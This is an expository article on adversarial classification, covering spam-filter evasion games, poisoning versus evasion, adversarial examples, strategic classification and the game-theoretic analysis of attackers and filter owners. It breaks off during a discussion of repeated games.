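# Adversarial classification: learning against an attacker whose goals oppose the classifier's

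## What is adversarial classification?

Adversarial classification is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers under attack. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and an attacker alters inputs so that the classifier mislabels them. Spam filtering is the standard example. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled the problem as a game between a spam filter and a spammer, and they found the same conflict in fraud detection, computer intrusion and web search.

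### How a filter learns, and what it takes for granted

A spam filter gives each message a label, "spam" or "legitimate", based on its features, which are measurable facts such as whether the word "free" occurs, whether there is a link, and how many images there are. To build the filter, its owner collects old messages that people have labelled (the training data). A learning algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest average loss on these messages, where loss is a number that grows with the rule's errors. The owner then measures the error rate on the test data, which are labelled messages held back from training.

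Many simple spam filters score a message by adding up the weights of its words. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter sends the message to the junk folder. Suppose the threshold is 2, "pills" weighs +3 and "free" weighs +2. A message with both words scores 5, so the filter catches it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "Thursday", which weigh −2 each, the score drops to 1 and the message gets through with its advertisement unchanged.

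Spam in the inbox is a false negative, and a legitimate message in the junk folder is a false positive. Both harm the owner, who can move the threshold to get fewer of one but more of the other. A spammer may care about only one of them. In the 2004 game, the attacker cannot alter legitimate mail and gains nothing from its label, so he tries only to cause false negatives. It is a stronger assumption that the attacker fully opposes the classifier and prefers the wrong label on every input.

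The test error predicts future performance only if future messages come from the same distribution as the training and test data, a condition practitioners rarely state. Roughly, each kind of message must keep appearing as often as before. In the usual version of this condition, which statisticians call "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), every message is drawn separately from one fixed source.

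### Drift, and change that depends on the classifier

All real data drift over time. Mail looks different at Christmas, and new products bring new words. These changes would happen whichever filter was running, and the filter's owner can handle them by retraining on recent mail. Spammers cause a different kind of change, because what they send depends on what the filter blocks. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that existing methods for drift don't cover this case, since they let the data change over time but not as "a function of the classifier itself".

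In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the filter's parameters (the word weights, say) and let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, Q)$ be its average loss on mail drawn from the distribution $Q$. Under drift the owner faces $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D_t)$ at time $t$, and $D_t$ is the same for every choice of $\theta$. Against a spammer the owner faces

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)),$$

with $\theta$ in both places. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call $D(\cdot)$ the distribution map and count adversarial attacks as one case of a wider phenomenon, "performative prediction", in which deploying a model changes the data it meets. One of their other cases involves no ill will at all: a navigation system recommends the fastest road, drivers take the advice, and the road jams. So dependence on the classifier doesn't make a setting adversarial. Somebody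 must also be choosing the change in order to make the classifier fail.

This matters when an owner compares two filters on stored test data. Under drift, both scores become outdated, but both filters will face the same future mail. A spammer will instead adapt the mail to whichever filter is in use, and the stored test set contains no mail adapted to either one. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. The filter that scores better on unaltered data can be the less accurate one under even a weak attack.

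Retraining helps less here too, because attackers respond to each new filter. Biggio and Roli give image spam as an example. Text filters had become good enough that in 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside attached images. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added noise to the images, much like the noise in the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and defenders trained new classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam has since declined, though spammers went on finding other tricks.

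### Evasion and poisoning

The attacks described so far are evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a filter that is already trained. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the filter performs worse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two by stage, with poisoning at training time and evasion at deployment.

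Poisoning and evasion can do quite different damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a poisoning attack on a spam filter that raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary. The attack causes false positives on ordinary mail, which don't help a spammer trying to evade the filter.

Histories of the field sometimes confuse evasion with poisoning. A 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li concerns poisoning, since it studies errors that an adversary plants in the training examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) counts it among the earliest work on poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues list it among the early work on evasion. The two can overlap in practice. If an owner retrains a classifier on incoming mail, the messages that evade it this week become part of next week's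 training data. Still, most of the theory concerns evasion of a classifier that stays fixed while the attacker changes the input.

### Why the attacker needs a limit

If a spammer could freely turn any message into any other, he could beat any filter that lets even one message through by always sending that message. Only a filter that blocks all mail would stop him. An attacker who wanted every message misclassified, and could change legitimate messages just as freely, could replace all spam with a message the filter passes and all legitimate mail with one it blocks. Any filter that uses both labels would then be wrong every time. The best remaining rule is to ignore the message and always give the more common label. If 40% of mail is spam, this rule passes everything and has a 40% error rate. More data or a better algorithm can't reduce that error, so every useful theory has to limit what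 the attacker can do.

One way to model the attacker's limits is a manipulation cost $c(x, x')$, which measures the money, effort or usefulness lost by changing input $x$ into $x'$. The attacker changes a message only when a wrong label is worth more to him than this cost. As Dalvi and colleagues observe, a spammer won't edit his message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a clearer example from review spam, where a message may exist only to carry a link to malicious software, so deleting the link would help it pass the filter but defeat its purpose.

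The other way is a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, a hard limit on distance:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker can make any change within this limit at no cost and none beyond it, so a budget is an extreme cost function that is zero up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond. A cost function combined with a fixed gain also produces a boundary much like a budget. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the labels are −1 and +1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and nobody makes a change that costs 2 or more.

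A cost function requires the modeller to know facts about the spammer's business, whereas a budget requires only a measure of distance. A budget suits images because a small enough change to every pixel leaves a picture of the same thing. It suits text less well, because words don't vary smoothly and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A small budget can still do a lot of harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why with the same kind of additive score as in the spam filter above. If there are $n$ features whose weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the score moves by

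$$\varepsilon m n.$$

With illustrative values of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.5$, the score moves by about 4 for a small image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 features, one per pixel. It moves by 750 for a modest colour photograph with roughly 150,000 features. In both cases, no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

### The contest as a game

Game theory provides terms for describing two parties who each choose based on what the other might do. This example simplifies the image-spam case and uses invented numbers. The owner can run a filter that inspects words or one that inspects images, and the spammer can send text or images. Each entry is the number of spam messages, out of 100, that reach the inbox.

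| | Spammer sends text | Spammer sends images |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner runs the word filter** | 10 | 60 |
| **Owner runs the image filter** | 50 | 20 |

The spammer wants more spam to get through, while the classifier's owner wants less. If each message that gets through benefits the spammer as much as it harms the owner, their goals are fully opposed and this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

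A best response is the move that serves a player best, given what the other does. The spammer's best response to the word filter is to send images (60 versus 10 in the table). The owner's best response to images is the image filter. The spammer then goes back to text, and the owner goes back to the word filter. This cycle repeats without end, much as spammers and filter owners kept responding to each other after 2005.

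In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, but there is one if the players may choose at random. If the owner runs the word filter with probability $p$, text spam gets $50 - 40p$ messages through on average and image spam gets $20 + 40p$. Both equal 35 at $p = 3/8$, so the spammer can't gain by preferring one kind. If the spammer sends each kind half the time, an average of 35 messages get through whichever filter the owner runs, so the owner can't gain by switching.

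In practice, owners usually deploy a filter first, and spammers respond to it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. An owner who must commit to a single filter should pick the image filter and lose 50, since the word filter would lose 60. An owner who commits to the 3/8 mixture and reveals the odds, but not which filter was drawn, loses only 35. This matches the equilibrium because, by the minimax theorem, a zero-sum game with random choices has the same value whether or not one side has to reveal its strategy first. Researchers still use Stackelberg games; *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) applies them to learners who face manipulated data, with spam filtering among its examples.

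The game is no longer zero-sum if the spammer has a manipulation cost that the owner doesn't receive as a gain. Suppose sending images lowers the spammer's payoff by the equivalent of 55 delivered messages, perhaps because hardly anyone acts on a picture. Against the word filter, images now bring him 60 − 55 = 5, while text brings 10. He sends text, the owner keeps the word filter, neither gains by switching, and 10 messages get through. An owner who assumed full opposition and kept the 3/8 mixture would let in 35, because the mixture guards against images that the spammer no longer has a reason to send.

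Michael Brückner and colleagues called the zero-sum assumption overly pessimistic, according to Dasgupta and Collins's *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). The survey classifies the 2004 spam game as zero-sum, and so do Hardt and colleagues. This is a mistake, because each player in that game has its own utilities and costs, and nothing requires the players' payoffs to sum to zero.

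### A short history

Biggio and Roli's history dates the field to 2004, before the work on neural networks that many readers assume started it. The spam game appeared that year, and soon after, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek also showed that a few well-chosen edits defeat filters that add up word weights. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested one that detects malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. The attack did so poorly because it was suited to linear classifiers. In the same year Biggio and others evaded nonlinear classifiers too, by using the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest.

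Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came upon the same problem by accident while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label, and found changes that were nearly invisible. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. This is good evidence that the errors come from the direction of the change and have little to do with its size. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues made such examples quick enough to generate for use in training, which began adversarial training as a practical defence. Theorists still study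 the phenomenon, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Another line of work comes from economics and starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues applied the law to classification, using school admissions as an example. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might use it as a feature, and parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody reads. The parents want their child admitted whether or not that is the correct decision. Sometimes it is correct, and when a good college admits a good student, both benefit, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

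## How does a fully opposed attacker differ from a self-interested or a cooperative one?

Spammers who pad their messages and parents who buy unread books both change features to get a different label. They differ in which label they want, which one number per person can express. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) describe each person by features $x$, a true label $y$ (either +1 or −1) and a preference $r$, the amount the person gains from the label +1 compared with −1. The sign of $r$ matches the label the person wants, and its size is how strongly they want it.

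Facing a classifier $h$, the person moves to the features $z$ that maximise

$$r\cdot \mathbb{1}[h(z)=1] - c(z;x).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[h(z)=1]$ equals 1 if $h$ gives $z$ the label +1 and 0 otherwise, and $c(z;x)$ is the manipulation cost of making $x$ look like $z$. So people move only when the move gets them the label they want at a cost of no more than $|r|$. Moving doesn't change their true label. An attic full of new books doesn't make a child better at school, and a college that admits him because of the books has made an error. An applicant who studies harder, however, may come to deserve the new label. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) treats models of such improvement as a separate line of work.

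Each setting corresponds to a choice of $r$. If $r = 0$ for everyone, nobody reacts and this is ordinary classification. If $r = 1$ for everyone, they all want to be accepted whether or not they deserve it, as Hardt and colleagues assumed of college applicants. Under full opposition, $r$ has the opposite sign to $y$, so everyone wants the opposite of the label they deserve. If $r$ has the same sign as $y$, everyone wants the label they deserve, and incentives are aligned.

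Sundaram and colleagues describe full opposition as the case in which $r$ can be 1 or −1. This is a little loose, since alignment uses the same two values. Whether people are opposed depends on how their values of $r$ relate to their true labels, and in real populations the two may be unrelated. The paper's example is the simple rules that decided who got a COVID-19 test early in the pandemic. People who could work from home and had paid leave wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without leave preferred to avoid one, because a positive result would cost them their pay. Both signs of $r$ occurred in one population, and they depended more on people's jobs than on their health.

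A fully opposed attacker also needs to know more than a self-interested one. He has to know the true label to make the classifier get it wrong, while an applicant who only wants to get in doesn't need to know whether he deserves to. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, make this explicit by giving each user private information, which for adversarial users is the true label.

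### One set of scores, four kinds of people

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the true label is positive for scores of 5 or more. The classifier accepts everyone at or above a threshold score. Moving lowers a person's utility by the distance moved, and $|r|$ is at most 1, so anyone who cares about the label will move by up to 1 to get it. The table gives the share of people who end up with the wrong label.

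| Threshold | Nobody reacts | Self-interest | Full opposition | Aligned incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

With an acceptance threshold of 5, self-interested people with scores between 4 and 5 raise them to 5 and get in, so the error rate is 10%. Under full opposition, those people do the same, but people with scores between 5 and 6, who deserve acceptance, also lower theirs to just under 5, which brings the error rate to 20%. With aligned incentives, nobody has a reason to change their score, since the threshold already gives everyone the right label.

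A short formula explains the whole table. Write $s$ for a person's original score, $t$ for the threshold, and $d$ for the direction of the label they want (+1, −1, or 0 if they don't care). The person ends up with the right label when

$$y\,(s - t + d) > 0.$$

Levanon and Rosenfeld derive a condition of this form for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, using a reach of 2 instead of the score example's 1.

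Under self-interest, $d$ is 1 for everyone and the condition becomes $y\,(s-(t-1)) > 0$, as if nobody had reacted and the threshold were one point lower. Under full opposition, $d = -y$ and the condition becomes $y\,(s-t) > 1$. Wherever the threshold is, everyone within one point of it gets the wrong label. This two-point band holds 20% of the people. If the threshold is between 4 and 6, the band contains the true boundary at 5, and everyone outside the band gets the right label. If the threshold is farther away, the people between the true boundary and the band are also mislabeled. No classifier, even one that isn't a threshold, gets below 20% error here. With aligned incentives, $d = y$ and the condition becomes $y\,(s-t) > -1$, so everyone within one point of the threshold gets the right label.

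### Why raising the bar works only against self-interest

An owner who expects self-interested people can set the threshold at 6 and make no errors. People between 4 and 5 can't reach it, but people between 5 and 6 can, and they do because they want to be accepted too. The stricter rule's accuracy depends on their effort, since it would reject all of them if they stayed where they were. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes the truly negative people as acting "against" the system and the truly positive ones as cooperative.

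A fully opposed attacker does not cooperate in this way. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 still keeps out the people between 4 and 5, but the people between 6 and 7, who deserve acceptance and were safe at the lower threshold, can now lower their scores enough to be rejected. Each group is 10% of the population, so the owner's total error does not change.

Hardt and colleagues worked out the self-interested case in general, as a game between two players whom they call Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ with values +1 and −1. Contestant sees it and picks a new input $\Delta(x)$ for every original input $x$. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose label after the move is correct,

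$$\Pr\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big],$$

where $h$ now stands for the true labels, and Contestant's payoff is the average of $f(\Delta(x)) - c(x,\Delta(x))$. The most Jury can get, if Contestant plays a best response, is called the strategic maximum. In the score example the strategic maximum is 100%, and threshold 6 attains it.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the maximum when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$ is $\max\{0,\, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$, where $c_2$ depends only on the destination and $c_1$ only on the starting point. The cost of owning more books has this form, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra books and having fewer costs nothing. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they assumed was only roughly right.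 The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

The perfect score in the example depends on everyone being able to move the same distance. Suppose that half the people can move by 1 and the other half can't move at all, perhaps because they have no money for books. At threshold 5, half of the people between 4 and 5 get in wrongly, for an error of 5%. At threshold 6, half of those between 5 and 6 are wrongly kept out, which is also 5%, and any threshold in between gives the same total. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 therefore only replaces wrongful admissions with wrongful rejections of qualified people who have no money.

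Even when the stricter rule makes no errors, it burdens some qualified people. At threshold 5, no qualified person has to raise their score, but at threshold 6, everyone between 5 and 6 must raise theirs, by half a point on average, to get the result they already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, more conservative decision boundaries benefit the institution and leave the people it classifies worse off.

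### When people want the right answer

In the standard examples of strategic classification, an institution decides who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that many systems instead make predictions for people to use. Users of a search engine or a recommendation system want accurate results, and so does its owner. If users change what they tell the system, they do it to make the results more accurate.

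Their formal definition compares accuracy with and without reactions. A task is incentive-aligned if there is some classifier $h$ such that, for every classifier $h'$ the owner could have chosen,

$$\Pr\big[h(\Delta_h(x)) \neq y\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[h'(x) \neq y\big].$$

So at least one classifier does as well when people react to it as the best classifier does when nobody reacts. The definition compares error rates, so people's wishes matter only through the moves they make. Self-interested people in the score example therefore satisfy it too, because the lowest error is 0% both when nobody reacts (at threshold 5) and when people act in their own interest (at threshold 6). People can count as "aligned" in this formal sense even if they would happily take a label they don't deserve.

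People who want the right label can reduce error when the score alone doesn't determine it. In a variant of the example, a random half of the people between 4 and 6 are truly positive. The owner can only guess the labels of this fifth of the population, so no threshold gets below 10% error if nobody reacts. If people know their own labels and want to be classified correctly, threshold 5 makes no errors, because everyone between 4 and 6 can move to the correct side. Self-interested people all move up regardless of their labels, so their movement reveals nothing and the best error stays at 10%.

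Real users may be mistaken about themselves. Levanon and Rosenfeld study a "noisy labels" model in which each user's belief about their own label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ (here a probability, not a perturbation budget), and users act on their beliefs in good faith. In the changed example, the error at threshold 5 is $20\% \times \varepsilon$, which improves on the 10% baseline as long as users are right more often than not. If they are always wrong, they behave exactly like fully opposed attackers, and the error is 20%.

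Levanon and Rosenfeld's other model is closer to a real product, in that users remember a few items they have tried and adjust their profiles so that the system's predictions would have been right about those items. They tested it on real ratings of 300 coats by 290 shoppers, with simulated adjustments. With as few as four remembered coats, the task was incentive-aligned. With 24, a method that anticipated the adjustments was 6.4% more accurate than standard training. Because the adjustments were simulated, the experiment supports the method more than the claim that shoppers behave this way. Regardless of the experiment, an owner whose users want correct predictions should tell them how the classifier works, so that their changes help as much as possible.

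*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) uses "alignment" in yet another sense, to describe whether people are better off when an institution stops ignoring their reactions and starts anticipating them. In the original score example, the institution does this by raising the threshold from 5 to 6, and nobody gains in the short term. People between 4 and 5 lose their acceptance, and people between 5 and 6 must now raise their scores to keep theirs. The paper also allows for harm from a wrong acceptance, such as a loan that the borrower can't repay. If that harm is large enough, people between 4 and 5 are better off under the stricter rule, even though they would have tried to get past the laxer one.

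### Three meanings of "opposed"

Writers on adversarial classification call an attacker opposed in at least three senses, and results that hold in one can fail in another.

Full opposition, as in the table, is the strongest condition on what the attacker wants, since it requires opposition on every input. Where there are more than two labels, a fully opposed attacker welcomes any wrong one. Ehrenberg and colleagues doubt that many real attackers are like this. Sellers want their goods to look more expensive, never cheaper, and someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from most other confusions. They also show mathematically that defending against a fully opposed attacker is the same as defending against the worst of all possible attackers with the same reach, whatever those attackers want.

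This is why the full-opposition column has the largest number in every row of the table, sometimes tied with another column. An owner who plans for full opposition gets a guarantee that holds against everybody. But the guarantee doesn't help the owner choose between thresholds 4 and 6, since both have a worst-case error of 20%. If the people are self-interested, the error is 20% at threshold 4 and 0% at threshold 6.

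Many attackers, like the spammer in the 2004 game, oppose the classifier only on malicious inputs. In the score example, let "positive" mean legitimate, with $r = 1$ for spam and $r = 0$ for legitimate mail. The best error is now 10%, half of what it is under full opposition, and any threshold from 5 to 6 achieves it. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 doesn't reduce the error here either, because legitimate senders don't react by raising their scores to meet it.

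Sundaram and colleagues' terms can mislead here. They call a problem "adversarial" if every truly negative person has $r \ge 0$ and every truly positive person has $r \le 0$, which includes the indifferent spammer. They call it "essentially adversarial" if every truly negative person wants acceptance at least as much as every truly positive person does. Plain self-interest meets this second condition because everyone has $r = 1$, and of the settings in the table only alignment fails it. They chose the condition because it helps to mark where learning is computationally easy, and it is a poor measure of hostility.

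In the remaining sense, "fully opposed" means that the attacker and the classifier's owner are in a strictly zero-sum game, where any loss to one is an equal gain to the other. An attacker can prefer the wrong label on every input and still not meet this condition, because manipulating inputs lowers his payoff without raising the owner's.

### What zero-sum payoffs buy

Theorists put up with the zero-sum assumption because so much follows from it. The central result is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Let $u$ be the owner's payoff, and let each player choose at random from their possible moves, the owner with probabilities $\sigma$ and the attacker with probabilities $\tau$. Then

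$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) \;=\; \min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau).$$

On the left, the owner commits first and the attacker replies; on the right, the attacker commits first and the owner replies. The order of moves makes no difference only because the players can randomize. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes that in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player who must announce heads or tails in advance always loses.

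The theorem also implies that an owner facing a competent attacker loses nothing by planning for the worst case. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows that in a zero-sum game, the strategy with the best worst case is both an equilibrium strategy and the best one to commit to. It is a best response to an opponent who plays well, but another strategy may do better against one who plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock is better than randomizing against a player who always picks scissors.

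A manipulation cost can remove both advantages. Suppose the delivery numbers in the example of text and image spam stay the same, but making images lowers the spammer's payoff by the equivalent of 20 delivered messages. Each cell gives the number of messages that get through, which is the owner's loss, and then the spammer's payoff after this deduction.

| | Spammer sends text | Spammer sends images |
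|---|---|---|
| **Owner runs the word filter** | 10 / 10 | 60 / 40 |
| **Owner runs the image filter** | 50 / 50 | 20 / 0 |

If the players choose at the same time, both choose at random in the only equilibrium. The owner runs the word filter with probability 5/8, so the spammer's average payoff is 25 from either kind of spam. The spammer sends each kind half the time, so the owner's average loss is 35 under either filter.

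If the owner commits first and announces a probability just under 5/8, text becomes slightly more profitable than images. The spammer then sends only text, and about 25 messages get through instead of 35. If the spammer commits first, his best choice is still half and half, and 35 messages get through again, about ten more than when the owner commits first.

Planning for the worst case is also no longer the owner's best approach. The 3/8 mixture, with its loss of 35, is still the safest strategy, but the spammer responds to it by sending text every time. An owner who knew the spammer's costs could have held him to 25.

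Other departures from zero-sum payoffs do no such damage. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study an attacker whose goals oppose the defender's only on malicious inputs. The attacker earns a reward from the attack he chooses and incurs a penalty if it is detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses from false alarms on ordinary users. The payoffs don't sum to zero, because nobody gains what the defender loses from false alarms. But that loss depends only on the defender's choice of classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing his choices. Dritsoula and colleagues criticize other work for assuming zero-sum payoffs, which they find too pessimistic, yet they can solve their own game only because it is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

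The same trick, crediting the owner with 20 whenever the spammer sends images, works for the spammer's 20 only if the two choose at the same time. The credit then changes nothing, because the owner can't influence what the spammer sends. An owner who commits first can influence it, and the credit would tempt them to encourage image spam. So the simultaneous game has the same equilibrium as the zero-sum game, but the best commitment is different. With false alarms this problem doesn't arise, because the trick leaves the owner's own payoff unchanged, and committing first brings the owner no advantage.

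Order can matter even more when people are self-interested. According to Conitzer, an owner who can commit to any random strategy does at least as well as in equilibrium, provided that the other player settles ties in the owner's favor. The owner can still be better off following than leading. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) reports simulations with logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. In several of them, both the decision-maker and the people classified had lower losses when the people moved first. In a zero-sum game, the two sides could never both prefer the same order, because any change that helps one hurts the other.

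## How can a classifier anticipate an attacker who responds to it?

If the owner of a spam filter can work out how a spammer will respond to a given filter, they can choose one that still works after the response, instead of waiting for spammers to adapt and then fixing the filter. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to do this for one simple type of filter, and much of the later work tries to remove an assumption they had to make.

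### The spammer's cheapest disguise

In the game, the classifier's owner gets a utility $U_C(\hat y, y)$ for giving the label $\hat y$ to a message whose true label is $y$ (+ for spam, − for legitimate mail). The spammer gets $U_A(\hat y, y)$, minus the manipulation cost $W(x,x')$ of changing message $x$ into $x'$. In the experiments, the owner gained 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each spam message that got through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing otherwise.

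This game has far too many strategies to search for a Nash equilibrium. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible filters, and for ten features the number of filters has 309 digits. Dalvi and colleagues instead let the players take turns. The owner trains a filter as if nobody would respond to it, the spammer plays a best response, and the owner then plays a best response to that.

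The owner's starting point is naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent of one another once the label is known. Under that assumption the evidence from each feature simply adds up:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. Each term in the sum acts like a word weight in an additive filter, and the owner estimates it by counting how often the word occurs in each kind of mail. The threshold comes from the owner's utilities. Blocking a message pays when the odds of spam exceed

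$$\frac{U_C(-,-)-U_C(+,-)}{U_C(+,+)-U_C(-,+)},$$

which is 11/2 = 5.5 when the penalty for a blocked legitimate message is 10, and 500.5 when it is 1,000.

The spammer only needs to get the log-odds down to the threshold. Suppose his message is 2.4 above it, and he can add three words that lower the log-odds by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Each word he adds also lowers his utility by 1. No single word is enough, but the first two together lower the log-odds by 2.5. His best disguise therefore lowers his utility by 2, and he uses it if getting through raises his utility by more than 2. If getting through raises it by less, he sends the message unaltered and the filter blocks it.

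When every word costs the same, the spammer can just add the most useful words first. With unequal costs this can fail. Suppose he pays 0.1 per character. One ten-letter word lowers the log-odds by 1.6, and two eight-letter words lower it by 1.2 each. The long word gives the most per character, but using it means paying 1.8 for the long word and a short one, while the two short words do the job for 1.6. In general, he has to solve an integer program, an optimization problem whose choices are all yes or no. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if he changes feature $i$ to the value $v$ and 0 if he doesn't, and let $\Delta_{i,v}$ be the resulting drop in log-odds. He solves

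$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i,v} W_i(x_i,v)\,\delta_{i,v}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,v}\Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v}\ \ge\ \mathrm{gap}(x),$$

with at most one new value per feature, where $\mathrm{gap}(x)$ is the message's distance above the threshold (2.4 in the example).

Finding the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a spam message past the classifier is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Rounding the log-odds to a grid makes the problem manageable, because the spammer can then find the lowest-cost way to close each smaller gap and build up to the full gap between the message's log-odds and the threshold. He can also skip messages that would cost more to disguise than their delivery is worth. For example, if delivery is worth 20 units of cost and no change lowers the log-odds by more than 1.5 per unit, he can skip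 any message more than 30 above the threshold.

### Working backwards from the message

The owner now knows how the spammer turns each original into a disguised message, and can run the reasoning in reverse. The attack leaves legitimate mail alone and doesn't change how much spam there is. It changes only how often each particular message turns up as spam. After the attack, that probability is

$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +),$$

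where $A(x)$ is what the spammer sends when he starts from $x$. So the owner adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would have ended up as $x'$, including $x'$ itself if the spammer would have left it alone.

In the example, the disguised message arrives 0.1 below the threshold. With a threshold of 5.5, its odds of being spam are about 5 to 1, so the ordinary filter lets it through. If each of the two added words normally occurs in 2% of spam, a spam message is 49 times as likely to lack the word as to contain it. Four originals could have led to this message: the message as it stands, the message without one of the words, without the other, and without either. Relative to the first, their probabilities are 1, 49, 49 and 2,401, which add up to 2,500. Multiplying the odds of spam by this total raises them to about 12,400 to 1, so the new filter blocks the message.

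A real message contains many words, and checking every combination of possible additions would take too long. Dalvi and colleagues shorten the search by ruling out unnecessary words. A word can belong to a disguise that takes the least effort only if removing it would push the message back above the threshold. They also found that counting only the originals that differ from the message by one change was usually enough. In the example, those originals alone raise the odds to almost 500 to 1.

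They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a false-positive penalty of 10 and no attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. The table gives the number missed under three simulated attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
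| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The word-adding attack got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the adversary-aware filter reversed that damage almost exactly. Swapping in synonyms was a weaker attack because a word has few of them, but the adversary-aware filter also recovered less. The large recovery from the word-adding attack is partly due to the simulated spammer using the same procedure that the filter was built to reverse. The experiment therefore shows that the reversal works, but gives little evidence of how closely real spammers follow the procedure.

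The aware filter also reduced false positives from 2 to 0 under both kinds of addition. If a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of disguise is evidence that it is legitimate. In the model this evidence is conclusive, since $P_A(x'\mid +)$ is zero for such a message. The same inference makes the filter deliver an obvious advertisement from a spammer who doesn't bother to disguise it, or from one who has learned how the filter works and leaves it undisguised on purpose.

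The approach is weak because it assumes that both players know all of each other's utilities and costs, and that the spammer knows the ordinary filter exactly. It also assumes that the spammer believes the filter has not been adjusted to counter him, while the owner believes he responds optimally to that ordinary filter. The training data must be free of poisoning. The costs must also obey the triangle inequality, so changing a feature in two steps never has a lower total cost than changing it directly.

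### Why the repeated game never settles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on the labels the filter had given, then prepared his next attack against the copy. The owner responded to the new attack as before. The copies performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

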